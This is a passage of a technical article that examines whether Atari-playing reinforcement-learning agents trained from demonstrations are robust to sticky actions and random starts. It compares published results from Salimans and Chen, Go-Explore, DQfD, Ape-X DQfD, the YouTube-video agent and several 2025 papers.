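Despite sticky actions, GORP reached the best possible average score with a fixed list of actions in 26 environments, about one in six. The environments are short, so delays have less time to affect the score, and a fixed list would work less well in a full game.

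Laidlaw and colleagues built SQIRL to check that a method similar to GORP, but which uses observations, could solve the sticky environments. SQIRL also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict scores from what it observes, so that experience in one state can help in similar ones. It solved 69 of the sticky environments, compared with 26 for GORP, which is good evidence that GORP did worse because it can't generalise across states.

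### Training with noise and testing with noise

These experiments test different things because the noise was present at different stages. Hausknecht and Stone added it after their agents had finished learning. Machado and colleagues, Castro and colleagues, and the second BRIDGE paper trained their agents under the same noise they used for scoring.

In Asterix, for example, DQN scored 3,501 points without noise and 3,123 with noise, but these scores came from different networks. The second network had 50 million frames to learn to cope with late actions. Its score shows that DQN can learn a robust way of playing when the game requires one. Only testing the first network with sticky actions could show whether it had also learned one.

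The same applies to an imitation agent that was trained in a deterministic game and scored well there. If the same algorithm also produced good results after training with sticky actions, that would be evidence in the algorithm's favour, but it would not show that the original agent had done more than memorise.

Testing a finished agent is more direct, but a low score has more than one explanation. The agent may have been replaying a list of actions and ignoring the screen. Or it may have been using the screen, but learned nothing about the positions that a late action puts it in because they never occurred in training. Comparing several levels of noise, or looking at where in the game the agent fails, can help to distinguish the two.

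Toromanoff and colleagues wanted training and testing to use the same conditions because they considered this closer to realistic tasks. They were responding to a debate started by Go-Explore, an algorithm that reached record scores in Montezuma's Revenge after exploring without noise. Their rule makes sense for comparing general learning algorithms, but finding out what a particular agent has learned from a particular recording requires noise that first appears at the test.

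### Software defaults and recent practice

Whether an experiment used sticky actions often depends on the name of the environment that the researcher loaded. Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, offered several versions of each game, with different defaults:

| Version | Stickiness (ς) | Frames per action |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 0.25 | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| v4 | 0 | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| Deterministic-v4 | 0 | 4 |
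| NoFrameskip-v4 | 0 | 1 |
| v5, older documentation | 0.25 | 5 |
| v5, current documentation | 0.25 | 4 |

The v0 environments had sticky actions and the v4 ones did not, so a higher version number does not mean more noise. Plain v4 still had some randomness, because it skipped a random number of frames. According to Gym's older documentation, v5 also used the full set of 18 actions. The Farama Foundation says that release 0.11 of the ALE cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping only NoFrameskip-v4 and v5. Researchers can still recreate the others by setting the options themselves.

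Recent papers vary just as much. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows the 2018 guidelines closely. Its 57-game comparison uses sticky actions, all 18 actions and episodes that last until the game is over. The paper notes that most work with sticky actions still gives the agent only the actions useful in each game, which should make the games easier.

*VS-Bench* (2025), a test of models that process both images and text, combines sticky actions (ς = 0.25) with 1 to 30 waiting steps at the start of Pong. It describes these settings as common practice and cites DQN as an example, but the comparison by Castro and colleagues lists DQN's published results as having no sticky actions. Readers of *VS-Bench* could therefore wrongly conclude that the original DQN scores were tested for robustness with sticky actions.

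The stickiness value alone can also mislead. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports ς = 0.25 and up to 30 no-ops, but discloses that each action lasts 16 frames because the software applied a frame skip of four twice. The agent therefore makes fewer than four decisions a second. A typical delay takes up a much smaller part of each action than it would with the usual four frames, so the noise is milder than it usually is at ς = 0.25.

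Some papers use sticky actions in only some of their runs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) has runs with ς = 0.25 and runs with sticky actions off. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both settings for Pong and for Freeway. Its sticky actions come from the ALE in some runs and from a separate software wrapper in others. For one set of Pong runs with sticky actions at 0%, it notes that the opponent is reactive. But a reactive opponent is still deterministic, so a memorised list of actions would work against it.

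## Agents trained from a demonstration, then tested with added noise

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen trained an agent from one recording of the game. The agent beat the recording's score, but when they tested it with sticky actions, it averaged about 13% of its earlier score. They added the noise only at the test, so the result is direct evidence about what the network had learned.

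### Practising from a person's checkpoints

Salimans and Chen built on an idea that Ionel-Alexandru Hosu and Traian Rebedea had tried two years earlier in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 checkpoints from a person's play in Montezuma's Revenge and another 100 in Private Eye, a game about a detective who drives around catching thieves. Each checkpoint was a copy of the console's memory. Whenever a training episode ended, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint instead of resetting the game. They expected at least some checkpoints to be close enough to a reward for DQN's random exploration to find it. They also stopped each training episode after 30 seconds, because these games don't penalise standing still and an idle agent would have filled its store of experience with useless frames.

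Hosu and Rebedea trained the agent for 50 million frames, then tested it from human starts with 5% random actions. It averaged 379.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 177.1 for random play, and 1,264.4 in Private Eye, compared with −41. Random play earns almost nothing from the usual start of Montezuma's Revenge, so nearly all of its 177.1 points came from the favourable starting positions.

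It is unclear whether the test starts were new to the agent, because Hosu and Rebedea describe using the 100 checkpoints for both training and testing in one passage but say in another that the two sets were different. Even two different sets from the same person's play could contain checkpoints only seconds apart. The agent collected nearby rewards but never learned to avoid monsters in Montezuma's Revenge, so the scores mainly support the claim that it had found short routes to the closest rewards.

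Hosu and Rebedea also used a person's play as extra training data. They recorded 5.5 hours of Montezuma's Revenge and drew half of each training batch from it. This agent scored only 218, but it trained for 15 million frames instead of 50 million, so the comparison favours the checkpoints.

### Learning the game from the end

Salimans and Chen also restored states from a recording, but in a fixed order, from the last to the first. They made the recording themselves with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The recording lasted about 15 minutes and reached a score of 71,500 points. They described themselves as novices and said that expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool.

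At first, the emulator starts every practice episode from a state near the end of the recording. An attempt succeeds if the agent scores at least as many points from that state as the demonstrator did. Once at least 20% of attempts succeed, the training program moves the starting point a little earlier. It repeats this until the starting point reaches the beginning of the game, and the agent then plays the whole game without help from the recording.

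In the first room, for example, the agent first starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump. After it has learned that jump, it starts halfway up the ladder to the key. Later it starts in front of the skull, and later still on the rope that leads down to the floor. At each stage it has little to discover, because it has already learned to play most of what follows.

The agent learns from the game's score, using PPO, and gets no reward for copying the demonstrator's moves. The recording supplies the starting states and the score to match. Because the network takes earlier frames into account, the program first feeds it the part of the recording that leads up to the starting state. Salimans and Chen ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel on 128 graphics processors for two weeks. The agent played about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of continuous play.

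Salimans and Chen found that moving the starting point gradually backwards through the demonstration, which Hosu and Rebedea's method did not do, was essential for getting any benefit from it.

### Why working backwards is faster

Salimans and Chen illustrated the gain with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent must pass through a sequence of N states to reach the only reward, which is at the end. In each state, one of two actions leads to the next state and the other sends the agent over the cliff and back to the beginning. The agent stores a separate action for each state, so nothing it learns in one state helps it in another.

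As with random play in Montezuma's Revenge, guessing from the beginning takes exponentially long, here on the order of 2ᴺ steps. If the agent starts one step from the end, it needs a single correct choice and learns it almost at once. From two steps away, it has one new choice to learn and one familiar step to walk, and so on. Learning the choice that lies k steps from the end takes a few attempts of up to k steps each, so the total is proportional to

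1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of N. For N = 20, the sum is 210, while 2²⁰ is about a million. For N = 50, the sum is 1,275, while 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. Salimans and Chen measured how many steps a standard learning algorithm took to reach a 95% success rate, averaged over 20 runs, and found the same pattern of growth.

OpenAI's web version of *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, published in July 2018, describes the learning time as linear in N, while the later paper describes it as quadratic. The number of attempts grows linearly with N, but the attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, so the number of steps grows quadratically.

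The argument is about how fast an agent can find a sequence of actions. In the blind cliff walk, the agent has nothing to look at and the game never varies, so a fixed list of actions solves it, and replaying the demonstrator's list would require no learning. The toy problem therefore explains why the method finds rewards quickly, but it can't show whether the resulting agent would cope with a late jump.

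The web version separates exploration from learning. Exploration means finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward. Learning means remembering that sequence and generalising to slightly different situations. Restoring states from the demonstration removes most of the exploration problem, and tests with added noise examine how well the agent generalises.

### One agent, four tests

Salimans and Chen reported the following results:

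| Game | Score |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | 71,500 |
| Agent, no added noise | 74,500 |
| Agent, 0 to 30 no-ops at the start | At least 71,500 in most games |
| Agent, sticky actions (ς = 0.25) | 10,000 on average |
| Agent, 1% random actions | 8,400 on average |

The agent had not simply memorised the demonstrator's joystick moves. It used a different frame skip from the recording and chose its actions with a little randomness, so Salimans and Chen thought it very unlikely to reproduce any particular sequence exactly. During training it generally could not reach the exact states that came later in the recording, so it had to treat similar states alike.

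The agent also picked up more diamonds than the demonstrator and finished in about 12 minutes instead of 15. Nearly nine minutes into the game, it collected a key that had reappeared, which Salimans and Chen had not known was possible, and used it to take a different route. Much of the rest of its game followed the demonstration.

The no-op and sticky-action tests support opposite conclusions about the same network. If Salimans and Chen had reported only the no-op test, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the agent was robust. Machado and colleagues had argued a year earlier that random starts are too weak a test, but gave no scores. These results are good evidence for their view, and they come from an ordinary neural network rather than an agent built to memorise.

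The difference probably arises because a no-op start disturbs the game only once. It delays the agent by at most half a second, in a room where little moves except the skull. The agent's own random choices had probably caused shifts of that size throughout training, so it had learned to get back onto its route. Sticky actions keep disturbing the agent throughout play, including in places where jumping late makes it fall.

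### How to read the fall to 10,000

A loss of 87% resembles the Brute's losses under sticky actions, but it doesn't show that the agent relied on memory to the same degree. The 74,500 points came from a single 12-minute game, and in a game that long, even rare mistakes can greatly reduce the score. According to Hosu and Rebedea, a player of Montezuma's Revenge starts with five lives. If the noise killed the character once every 20 seconds, the game would end after 100 seconds. If points also came at an even rate, the agent would keep 14% of its score, close to the 13% it did keep.

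Now suppose that the agent changes its action twice a second. In 20 seconds it makes 40 changes, of which about ten take effect late. It would then survive nine late actions out of ten and still lose most of its points. These numbers are only an illustration of how an agent's score can fall a lot even when it usually recovers.

In the random-action test, a 1% rate at the usual 15 decisions a second means a random action about every seven seconds, or about a hundred in a 12-minute game. A single one at a bad moment can make the agent lose a life.

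The 10,000 points would be easier to interpret if Salimans and Chen had also reported scores with sticky actions for a blind replay of the demonstration's moves and for a human player. By the calculation given earlier for lists of actions, the replay would almost certainly fall out of sync with the game within seconds, and the character would probably die in the first few rooms. Salimans and Chen say that people also lose a significant part of their score under this noise, though less than the agent did, but they call this evidence anecdotal and give no figures.

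They also believed that their scores under noise were better than any published before. They can only have meant scores under comparable noise, since their own table lists a higher score, 41,098, for an agent trained from YouTube videos.

Most plausibly, the agent had learned to play well only near the demonstrator's route. It could handle the small deviations that its own randomness produced in training, but sticky actions pushed it further away, into positions it had rarely or never practised. This fits with how Salimans and Chen had to train it. The agent made too many mistakes to match the demonstrator's final score if its actions were too random, but stopped discovering anything if they were too predictable. Salimans and Chen settled on a policy with little randomness, which kept the agent close to the route during training.

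All the results in the table describe one trained network. Training was too expensive for Salimans and Chen to measure how much results varied between runs, and OpenAI's web version mentions that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed. In Gravitar and Pitfall, they never found settings that let the agent work back to the start of the demonstration. They suspected that these games were harder for the agent to see, because they had trouble playing from the same shrunken picture themselves.

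### Go-Explore and its second phase

If the agent failed because it had never trained with late actions, training it with sticky actions should help. The Go-Explore team at Uber AI Labs tried something close to this, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method with demonstrations from a computer search instead of a person.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes the search, which takes place in the deterministic emulator. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached, counting screens that look alike when shrunk as the same place. It restores the emulator to one of these places, takes up to 100 mostly repetitive random actions, and saves any new place it finds with the list of actions that led there. If it finds a higher-scoring or shorter way to a known place, the new list replaces the old one. The search produces only lists of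 actions, without training a neural network, and like the Brute, it relies on each list having the same result every time.

The team called the second phase robustification. It treats the best lists as demonstrations and trains a network on them, starting near the end of each and working backwards, this time with sticky actions switched on. Each run used ten demonstrations from ten separate searches, and the program picked one at random for each practice episode. Some episodes began at the normal start of the game. The team also trained the network directly to imitate the demonstrated actions wherever they had led to more reward than it predicted.

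For the final test, Ecoffet and colleagues combined sticky actions with no-op starts. They chose the best version of each network and tested it on 1,000 new games, so that luck during selection could not inflate the score.

| Game | Lists found by the search, no noise | Trained network, sticky actions and no-ops | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 247 | 260 | 160 |
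| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The scores in the first column come from fixed lists of actions, so they are evidence about the search but not about whether an agent can react to the screen. The second column is evidence about that ability, at least in games that need precise timing. Freeway is a weak case because an agent can score fairly well there just by holding "up".

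In most of the games, the network scored higher with noise than the lists had without it, but this doesn't show that noise helps, because the networks had other advantages. The first column averages the best result of each of 50 searches, whereas each network had ten demonstrations and could follow the best of them. The networks also kept learning from the game's score, which Ecoffet and colleagues found was better than the search at picking up small extra rewards. Scores fell by 43% in Gravitar and 26% in Venture, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the noise from other difficulties in training.

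A network can score 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge at ς = 0.25, so the noise alone does not make the game too hard to play well. Most of the loss that left the earlier agent at 10,000 must come from what it had learned, and the most likely cause is the lack of noise in its training. However, the comparison is not controlled, because Ecoffet and colleagues also changed the number of demonstrations, their source, the network and the training method.

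### What extra information about the game added

Go-Explore's best-known scores come from a version in which the search grouped screens by facts about the game instead of by appearance. For Montezuma's Revenge, these facts were the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held. After the second phase, this version averaged 1,731,645 points with sticky actions, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. In Pitfall it averaged 102,571 points, out of a maximum of about 112,000.

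The default time limit of 400,000 frames limited the score in Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed it, one agent often passed 40 million points in games equivalent to about 58 hours. No memorised list of actions could stay synchronised with the game for that long under sticky actions, so this is very strong evidence that the network uses the screen to correct its timing.

It is much weaker evidence that the network could handle unfamiliar rooms. Montezuma's Revenge has three distinct levels. According to the announcement reproduced in Brain Networks Laboratory's *Go-Explore solves Montezumas Revenge* (2018), the later levels differ from one another only in the timing of events and the score on the screen. An agent that has mastered the first three can therefore keep playing for hours without meeting a new layout.

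### The dispute over searching without noise

The argument began as soon as Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before any paper was available. Uber reported an average of over 400,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge with the extra information about the game, and a score of over 35,000 without it, more than three times the previous best. But the team had tested its agents with random no-op starts, while the previous best came from a test with sticky actions. Critics objected that the two scores were not comparable.

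The team accepted that its results needed this context and added a section on randomness to the announcement. It repeated the second phase with sticky actions and obtained averages of 281,264 with the extra information and 33,836 without it. The first figure is about 30% below the original one, but the second is nearly unchanged. Both came from networks trained with sticky actions, so they show that the method can produce a robust agent, but not how the networks behind the original scores would have performed under noise they hadn't been trained on.

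The other objection was to the search, and new scores could not settle it. The Register (2018) reported that some people were unconvinced because Go-Explore works on a deterministic game. A robot in a real building cannot return to an earlier moment, and repeating its movements will not produce exactly the same result. On this view, Montezuma's Revenge was interesting because an agent had to explore it without such help, and a program that saves and restores the game has solved an easier problem. Toromanoff and colleagues' requirement that training and testing use the same conditions would also rule out Go-Explore's search.

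Ecoffet and colleagues replied that a learner may use determinism in training as long as the final policy passes a test with added noise. Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts, some of them unsafe, that researchers already do most of it in simulators, whose state can be saved and restored. To support their argument, they used a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Ordinary PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore's second phase produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. Because the arm was simulated, the result doesn't show that the policy would work on a physical one.

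A search without noise may also find a route that works only by luck. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is an overpass some distance away. The search can save its progress after each lucky gap in the traffic, so it eventually gets straight across. That route is shorter than the one over the overpass and replaces it in the archive. In the second phase, the network has to learn a crossing that no policy could make reliably, because the traffic is different each time. Ecoffet and colleagues report that this was not a major obstacle in their experiments, and suggest running the search many times to find which routes are dependable.

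Another version of Go-Explore restores no saved states. A network learns to return to places in the archive by playing, and explores from there. Sticky actions are on throughout training, so the agent has to repeat a route under noise, and one that depends on luck is less likely to survive. This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, again with the extra information about the game. In preliminary experiments, removing sticky actions made the problem much simpler.

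These scores are the most direct answer to the objection about the search, since they don't depend on a deterministic or resettable game. They are far below the 1,731,645 and 102,571 points of the version that restores states. Restoring states probably accounts for a good part of the gap, but the two versions were also trained differently and played Montezuma's Revenge by different rules. The version without restoring had to stop at its first lost life, because a bug in the ALE prevents a player on the last life from reaching the next level.

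## Published imitation scores that rest on random starts

Salimans and Chen's agent lost most of its score when they tested it with noise that was absent from its training. Three other well-known results on learning Atari games from demonstrations, all from Google DeepMind, were not tested this way. Their scores come from random starts, so their strength as evidence depends on how each method uses its demonstrations.

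### DQfD: recordings stored as experience

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a version of DQN that learns from a person's games as well as its own. One person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times, and the software logged the screens, actions and rewards. This gave between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game, very little compared with the 200 million frames that DQN trains on.

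DQfD trains on the recordings alone for the first 750,000 updates. Its network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in situation s, as DQN does. A recording shows only what the person did, so it contains no evidence about the other actions, and the network might give them absurdly high values. Hester and colleagues therefore added a penalty,

J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*),

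where a* is the person's action and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The penalty disappears only when the network rates the person's action at least 0.8 above every alternative. Other parts of the training make the estimates agree with the rewards that followed in the recording.

The agent then starts to play and adds its own attempts to the store of experience. When the store is full, it overwrites the oldest of these attempts, but never the recordings. The penalty for disagreeing with the person applies only to the recorded steps. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent drew on the recordings more often as training went on.

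DQfD averaged 4,638 points in Montezuma's Revenge, or 4,740 according to another table in the same paper. The human demonstrator's games had scored between 32,300 and 34,900. DQfD's figure is a training score, averaged over four runs and taken from the best stretch of three million steps. Choosing the best stretch probably inflates it. But the agent was still exploring with 1% random actions, so its games included some noise. Salimans and Chen's agent averaged 8,400 with random actions at the same rate, so the two agents are much closer than their headline scores suggest.

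A score this low is also evidence that DQfD was not replaying a recording, since an exact replay of the best one would have earned 34,900. Hester and colleagues trained another network by behavioural cloning alone, and it scored only 576. In most games, a network trained this way could not predict all of the human player's moves in its own training recordings, so a network may fail to memorise a recording even where memorising would be enough.

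In Private Eye, by contrast, behavioural cloning scored 43,048, slightly more than DQfD's 42,457, so training on the game's own score seems not to have improved on imitation alone.

### Ape-X DQfD: more practice and less copying

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X DQfD, a larger version of DQfD. The agent plays 128 copies of the game in parallel, with 0.1% to 10% of actions chosen at random. A quarter of each training batch comes from the person's recordings and the rest from the agent's own play. There is no separate first phase of training on the recordings alone, and the penalty for disagreeing with the person applies only to the best recorded game.

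Pohlen and colleagues tried removing that penalty in six games, and it made little difference. Without the recordings, the agent performed far worse in games with rare rewards. The recordings therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing the agent where the rewards were.

In its best game of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent matched the person's best score in less time. Pohlen and colleagues took its faster play as a strong sign that it did more than imitate. The speed rules out a replay of the person's moves at the person's pace, but a faster route may still be a fixed sequence, like those the Brute found. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would cope with a late jump.

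Determinism also matters to the mathematics of this method. Rewards in Atari games range from 1 point to many thousands, and large values make learning unstable. Pohlen and colleagues compressed the value estimates with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

They proved that in a deterministic game, learning with compressed values leads to the compressed form of the correct values. The proof does not carry over to games with random outcomes, because the average of compressed values is not the compressed average. Suppose an action earns either 0 or 100 points with equal probability, so it is worth 50 on average. Since h(0) = 0 and h(100) ≈ 10.05, the average compressed value is about 5.02, which corresponds to only 32 points. An agent that learned this value would prefer a guaranteed 40 points to the gamble.

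Sticky actions make outcomes random, which removes the guarantee. For random games, Pohlen and colleagues proved only that learning settles on a single answer if the agent discounts future rewards very heavily. With this h, a reward one step away would have to count for less than about 2% of an immediate one, but their agent counted it at 99.9%. The distortion may be small in practice, because most late actions change little, but their experiments do not measure it.

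### Learning from YouTube videos

Both of these methods need the person's actions and rewards, recorded in the same software that the agent uses. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, used ordinary videos of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, which contain no joystick data. The videos differ from the ALE's picture in size, shape and colour, and some include text or a player's avatar. They also differ from one another in timing because each player made different moves, so their frames don't line up.

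The first step was to train a network to recognise the same moment of the game in different videos. The network turns four consecutive frames into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Similar moments should get similar embeddings, even when the videos look different.

The matching moments weren't labelled, so Aytar and colleagues trained the network on two tasks that need no labels. In one, the network receives two frames from the same video and predicts how far apart they are, choosing between 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200 frames. It can do this by tracking things that change during the game, such as the positions of the player and enemies or the items collected, but a logo in the corner doesn't help. In the other task, it predicts whether a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack occur at the same time. Games make distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, so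 this task helps the network learn to recognise important events. The soundtrack is needed only to train the embedding, and the agent plays without sound.

Aytar and colleagues trained the embedding on three videos per game, none of them recorded in their version of the ALE. To check it, they took a frame from one video, found the nearest frame in another, and then found the frame in the first video nearest to that one. The search returned to within one frame of where it began for 44.2% of frames, compared with 30.5% using raw pixels. With a third video in the loop, the figures were 27.5% and 8.4%. The matching was far from perfect but good enough to train an agent.

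The second step turns a single video into a reward. Aytar and colleagues placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. Their videos run at about 15 frames a second, so the checkpoints are roughly one second of play apart. The reward is

r = 0.5 if u · v > 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where u is the embedding of the agent's current screen and v that of the checkpoint, both centred on zero and scaled to length one. The product u · v is 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The agent has to collect the checkpoints in order, although it may skip one at a time. There is no deadline, so an agent that arrives late still gets the reward.

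Aytar and colleagues then used IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent to maximise these rewards, either alone or together with the game's score. Their only change to IMPALA's network was to add the agent's similarity to each of the next two checkpoints as an input. The trained agent therefore uses the video while it plays, to measure how close it is to the next point on the route.

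The agent averaged 37,232.7 points in Montezuma's Revenge with the imitation reward alone and 58,175.1 when the game's score was added to the reward. Salimans and Chen list a lower figure for this agent, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.

### The scores beside their protocols

| Agent | Starts | Noise during play | Games averaged | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
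| DQfD | Up to 30 no-ops | 1% random actions | About 508, in training | 4,638 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Ape-X DQfD | No-op starts | None stated | 200 | 29,384 | 3,997 | 100,747 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Human starts | None stated | 200 | 22,781 | 3,368 | 61,895 |
| YouTube agent, imitation reward only | 1 to 30 no-ops | None stated | 200 | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| YouTube agent, with game score | 1 to 30 no-ops | None stated | 200 | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

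Pohlen and colleagues list average human scores of 4,753, 6,464 and 69,571 for no-op starts. The scores for Ape-X DQfD and the YouTube agent come from the best version of each.

None of the three papers reports a test with sticky actions, and no later re-test of DQfD, Ape-X DQfD or the YouTube agent is known, so the effect on their scores is unknown. Salimans and Chen's agent handled no-op starts well but lost 87% of its score with sticky actions. That figure can't simply be applied to the other three agents, because they learned in different ways and from different amounts of randomness.

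The human starts in the third row are a harder test than no-ops, and Pohlen and colleagues give results for all 42 games. Some loss is normal when part of the game is already over. The human averages, which indicate roughly how much, are 12% lower from human starts in Montezuma's Revenge, 7% lower in Pitfall and 8% lower in Private Eye. Ape-X DQfD's scores fell by 22%, 16% and 39% in the same games. It kept most of its score in Montezuma's Revenge, so it must have been able to continue from many points in the game. However, those points may have been similar to ones in its training data, because people take much the same route through the early rooms.

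In two other games, the agent's score fell much further than the human average. It dropped by 91% in Alien and by 96% in Amidar, a game about tracing the lines of a grid, while the human averages fell by about 10%. Rainbow, which learned without demonstrations, also lost 96% in Amidar. In Alien, Rainbow lost 37% and a version of the Ape-X agent without demonstrations lost 57%. Agents that practise from the usual opening can therefore depend on it heavily, whether or not they learn from demonstrations.

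### Why following one path works

The YouTube agent's reward encourages tracking, which means following one recorded path from beginning to end. An agent can do this closely in Private Eye, where the videos ended with scores between 101,500 and 101,800 and the agent scored over 98,000 even when it never received the game's score as a reward.

Tracking is efficient because it breaks a long search into short ones. Aytar and colleagues estimate that the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is about 100 steps from the start. If the agent had an even chance of getting each step right, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, attempts to get there by luck. With a checkpoint every 16 steps, it would need about 2¹⁶, or 66,000, attempts to reach each checkpoint and roughly 400,000 for the entire route, provided it remembers the parts it has already learned.

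The advantage depends on starting near the demonstrated path. After 30 no-ops in Montezuma's Revenge, the character is still standing where the video begins and only the moving objects have shifted, so the first checkpoint is just as close. An agent that started in an unfamiliar room would get no reward for finding its way back, and the recording would not show it how. DeepMind's later Hard-Eight tasks vary the starting conditions widely, which removes much of this advantage.

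Aytar and colleagues' agent still did considerably more than replay. It had no joystick data to copy, so it had to discover which actions led from one checkpoint to the next. It also had to use a video that looked different from its own screen. Agents trained on three different videos of Montezuma's Revenge all cleared the first level, so the result did not depend on one lucky recording.

These achievements concern how the agent found its route, but once it had found one, it could in principle have settled into a fixed sequence of moves. The best sign that it used the screen is that, according to Aytar and colleagues, it learned to time its jumps over enemies better while still following the player's path. The varying number of no-ops changes where an enemy is when the agent arrives, so one fixed jump time would not always work. But 30 possible starts allow only a limited range of enemy positions,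 and the agent could time its jumps well for those and still fail after an unexpected delay.

### Juliani's objection

Arthur Juliani, then a researcher at the games-software company Unity, criticised the excitement about these results in a July 2018 essay, *On "solving" Montezuma's Revenge*. The new agents had learned from demonstrations of a game that always unfolds in the same way, so they could succeed by learning one path. They needed neither the exploration that had made the game a hard test nor a general ability to play it. Juliani and colleagues later built *Obstacle Tower* (2019), a test environment designed with more emphasis on generalisation.

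OpenAI's web version of *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, published the same month, supplies much of a reply. It treats exploration as the harder of the two problems in games like this one, so a method that uses a demonstration to get past it has solved a substantial problem. It also points out that DeepMind's two 2018 methods, Ape-X DQfD and the YouTube agent, never restore a state from partway through the demonstration. Both agents had to reach every later room by playing from the beginning. Their random choices along the way changed the timing of everything that followed, so, like Salimans and Chen's agent, they had to treat similar screens alike instead of replaying a list of actions.

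This is a good answer to the charge of pure replay but a weaker one to the rest of Juliani's objection, because an agent can recover from small disturbances close to its path and still fail elsewhere. Go-Explore's second phase later showed that learning from a recording does not have to produce a fragile agent, but random starts can't show whether the 2018 agents were fragile.

### Two imitation papers from 2025

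Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented a method called ILDE in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* and tested it on six Atari games in OpenAI's Gym. Their experiments section and description of the set-up don't specify the stickiness or how episodes started, and neither can be inferred from the use of Gym because its versions had different defaults. Sticky actions had been available for years, but the paper reports no comparison with and without them, so their effect on ILDE's scores is unknown.

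Replaying the demonstration can't explain those scores, though, because ILDE receives only the first tenth of what the demonstrator did before losing a life. In Star Gunner, a life lasted 118 steps, so the agent had about 12 steps to learn from. It still averaged 25,361 points, against the demonstrator's 22,495. Across the six games, it averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score.

Most of this came from a reward for novelty. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the demonstration to predict the next screen, then rewarded the agent for reaching screens that the model predicted badly. This is close to the opposite of tracking. ILDE averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score without the part of the reward that favours resembling the demonstrator, but only 0.64 times without the novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on games where seeking novelty also earns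 points.

An agent that explores this way could still memorise what it discovers. In Q\*bert, ILDE averaged 70,566 points over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 75,310, so some runs must have found something worth many points that others missed. Zhao and colleagues do not say what it was. Q\*bert has the timing bug mentioned earlier, and a test with sticky actions would help to show whether the high scores depended on that bug.

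Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment with noise, in which they replaced between 1% and 50% of the demonstrator's actions in Beam Rider with random ones. ILDE still scored between 8,893 and 12,353, compared with 11,453 from the clean demonstration. This shows that ILDE can learn from a worse demonstration, but it doesn't test how well the trained agent performs when noise changes its own actions.

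Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) do report using sticky actions in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, DIIQN, learns from recorded screens that don't include the player's actions. It infers the missing actions from its own experience of how the game responds, and relies less on the recordings when its own estimates look better. They tested it on MinAtar, a set of five simplified games based on Atari titles.

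The recordings were two games from each of several DQN agents that had stopped training early. DIIQN also learned from the game's score. It finished between 24% and 130% above ordinary DQN in four of the games and level with it in Freeway. The environment included sticky actions, so no separate re-test is needed to show that DIIQN can learn under them.

It is less clear how demanding this was, because the description of the set-up includes neither the stickiness nor the starts. At ς = 0.1, a list with ten changes of action would run exactly on time in 35% of games, compared with the 5.6% calculated earlier for ς = 0.25. Two papers are far too few to show how imitation researchers usually run their tests.

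## Learning from recorded actions when the emulator sometimes ignores them

DIIQN learns from recordings that don't include the player's actions by inferring which action led from one screen to the next. Sticky actions make this harder, because the action the player chose is not always the one the emulator executed.

### Four frames of a sticky game

Suppose a figure walking right, one step per frame, has reached position 10. The agent chooses left and holds it for four frames, but the emulator repeats right for the first two.

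| Frame | Action chosen | Action executed | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | 11 |
| 2 | Left | Right | 12 |
| 3 | Left | Left | 11 |
| 4 | Left | Left | 10 |

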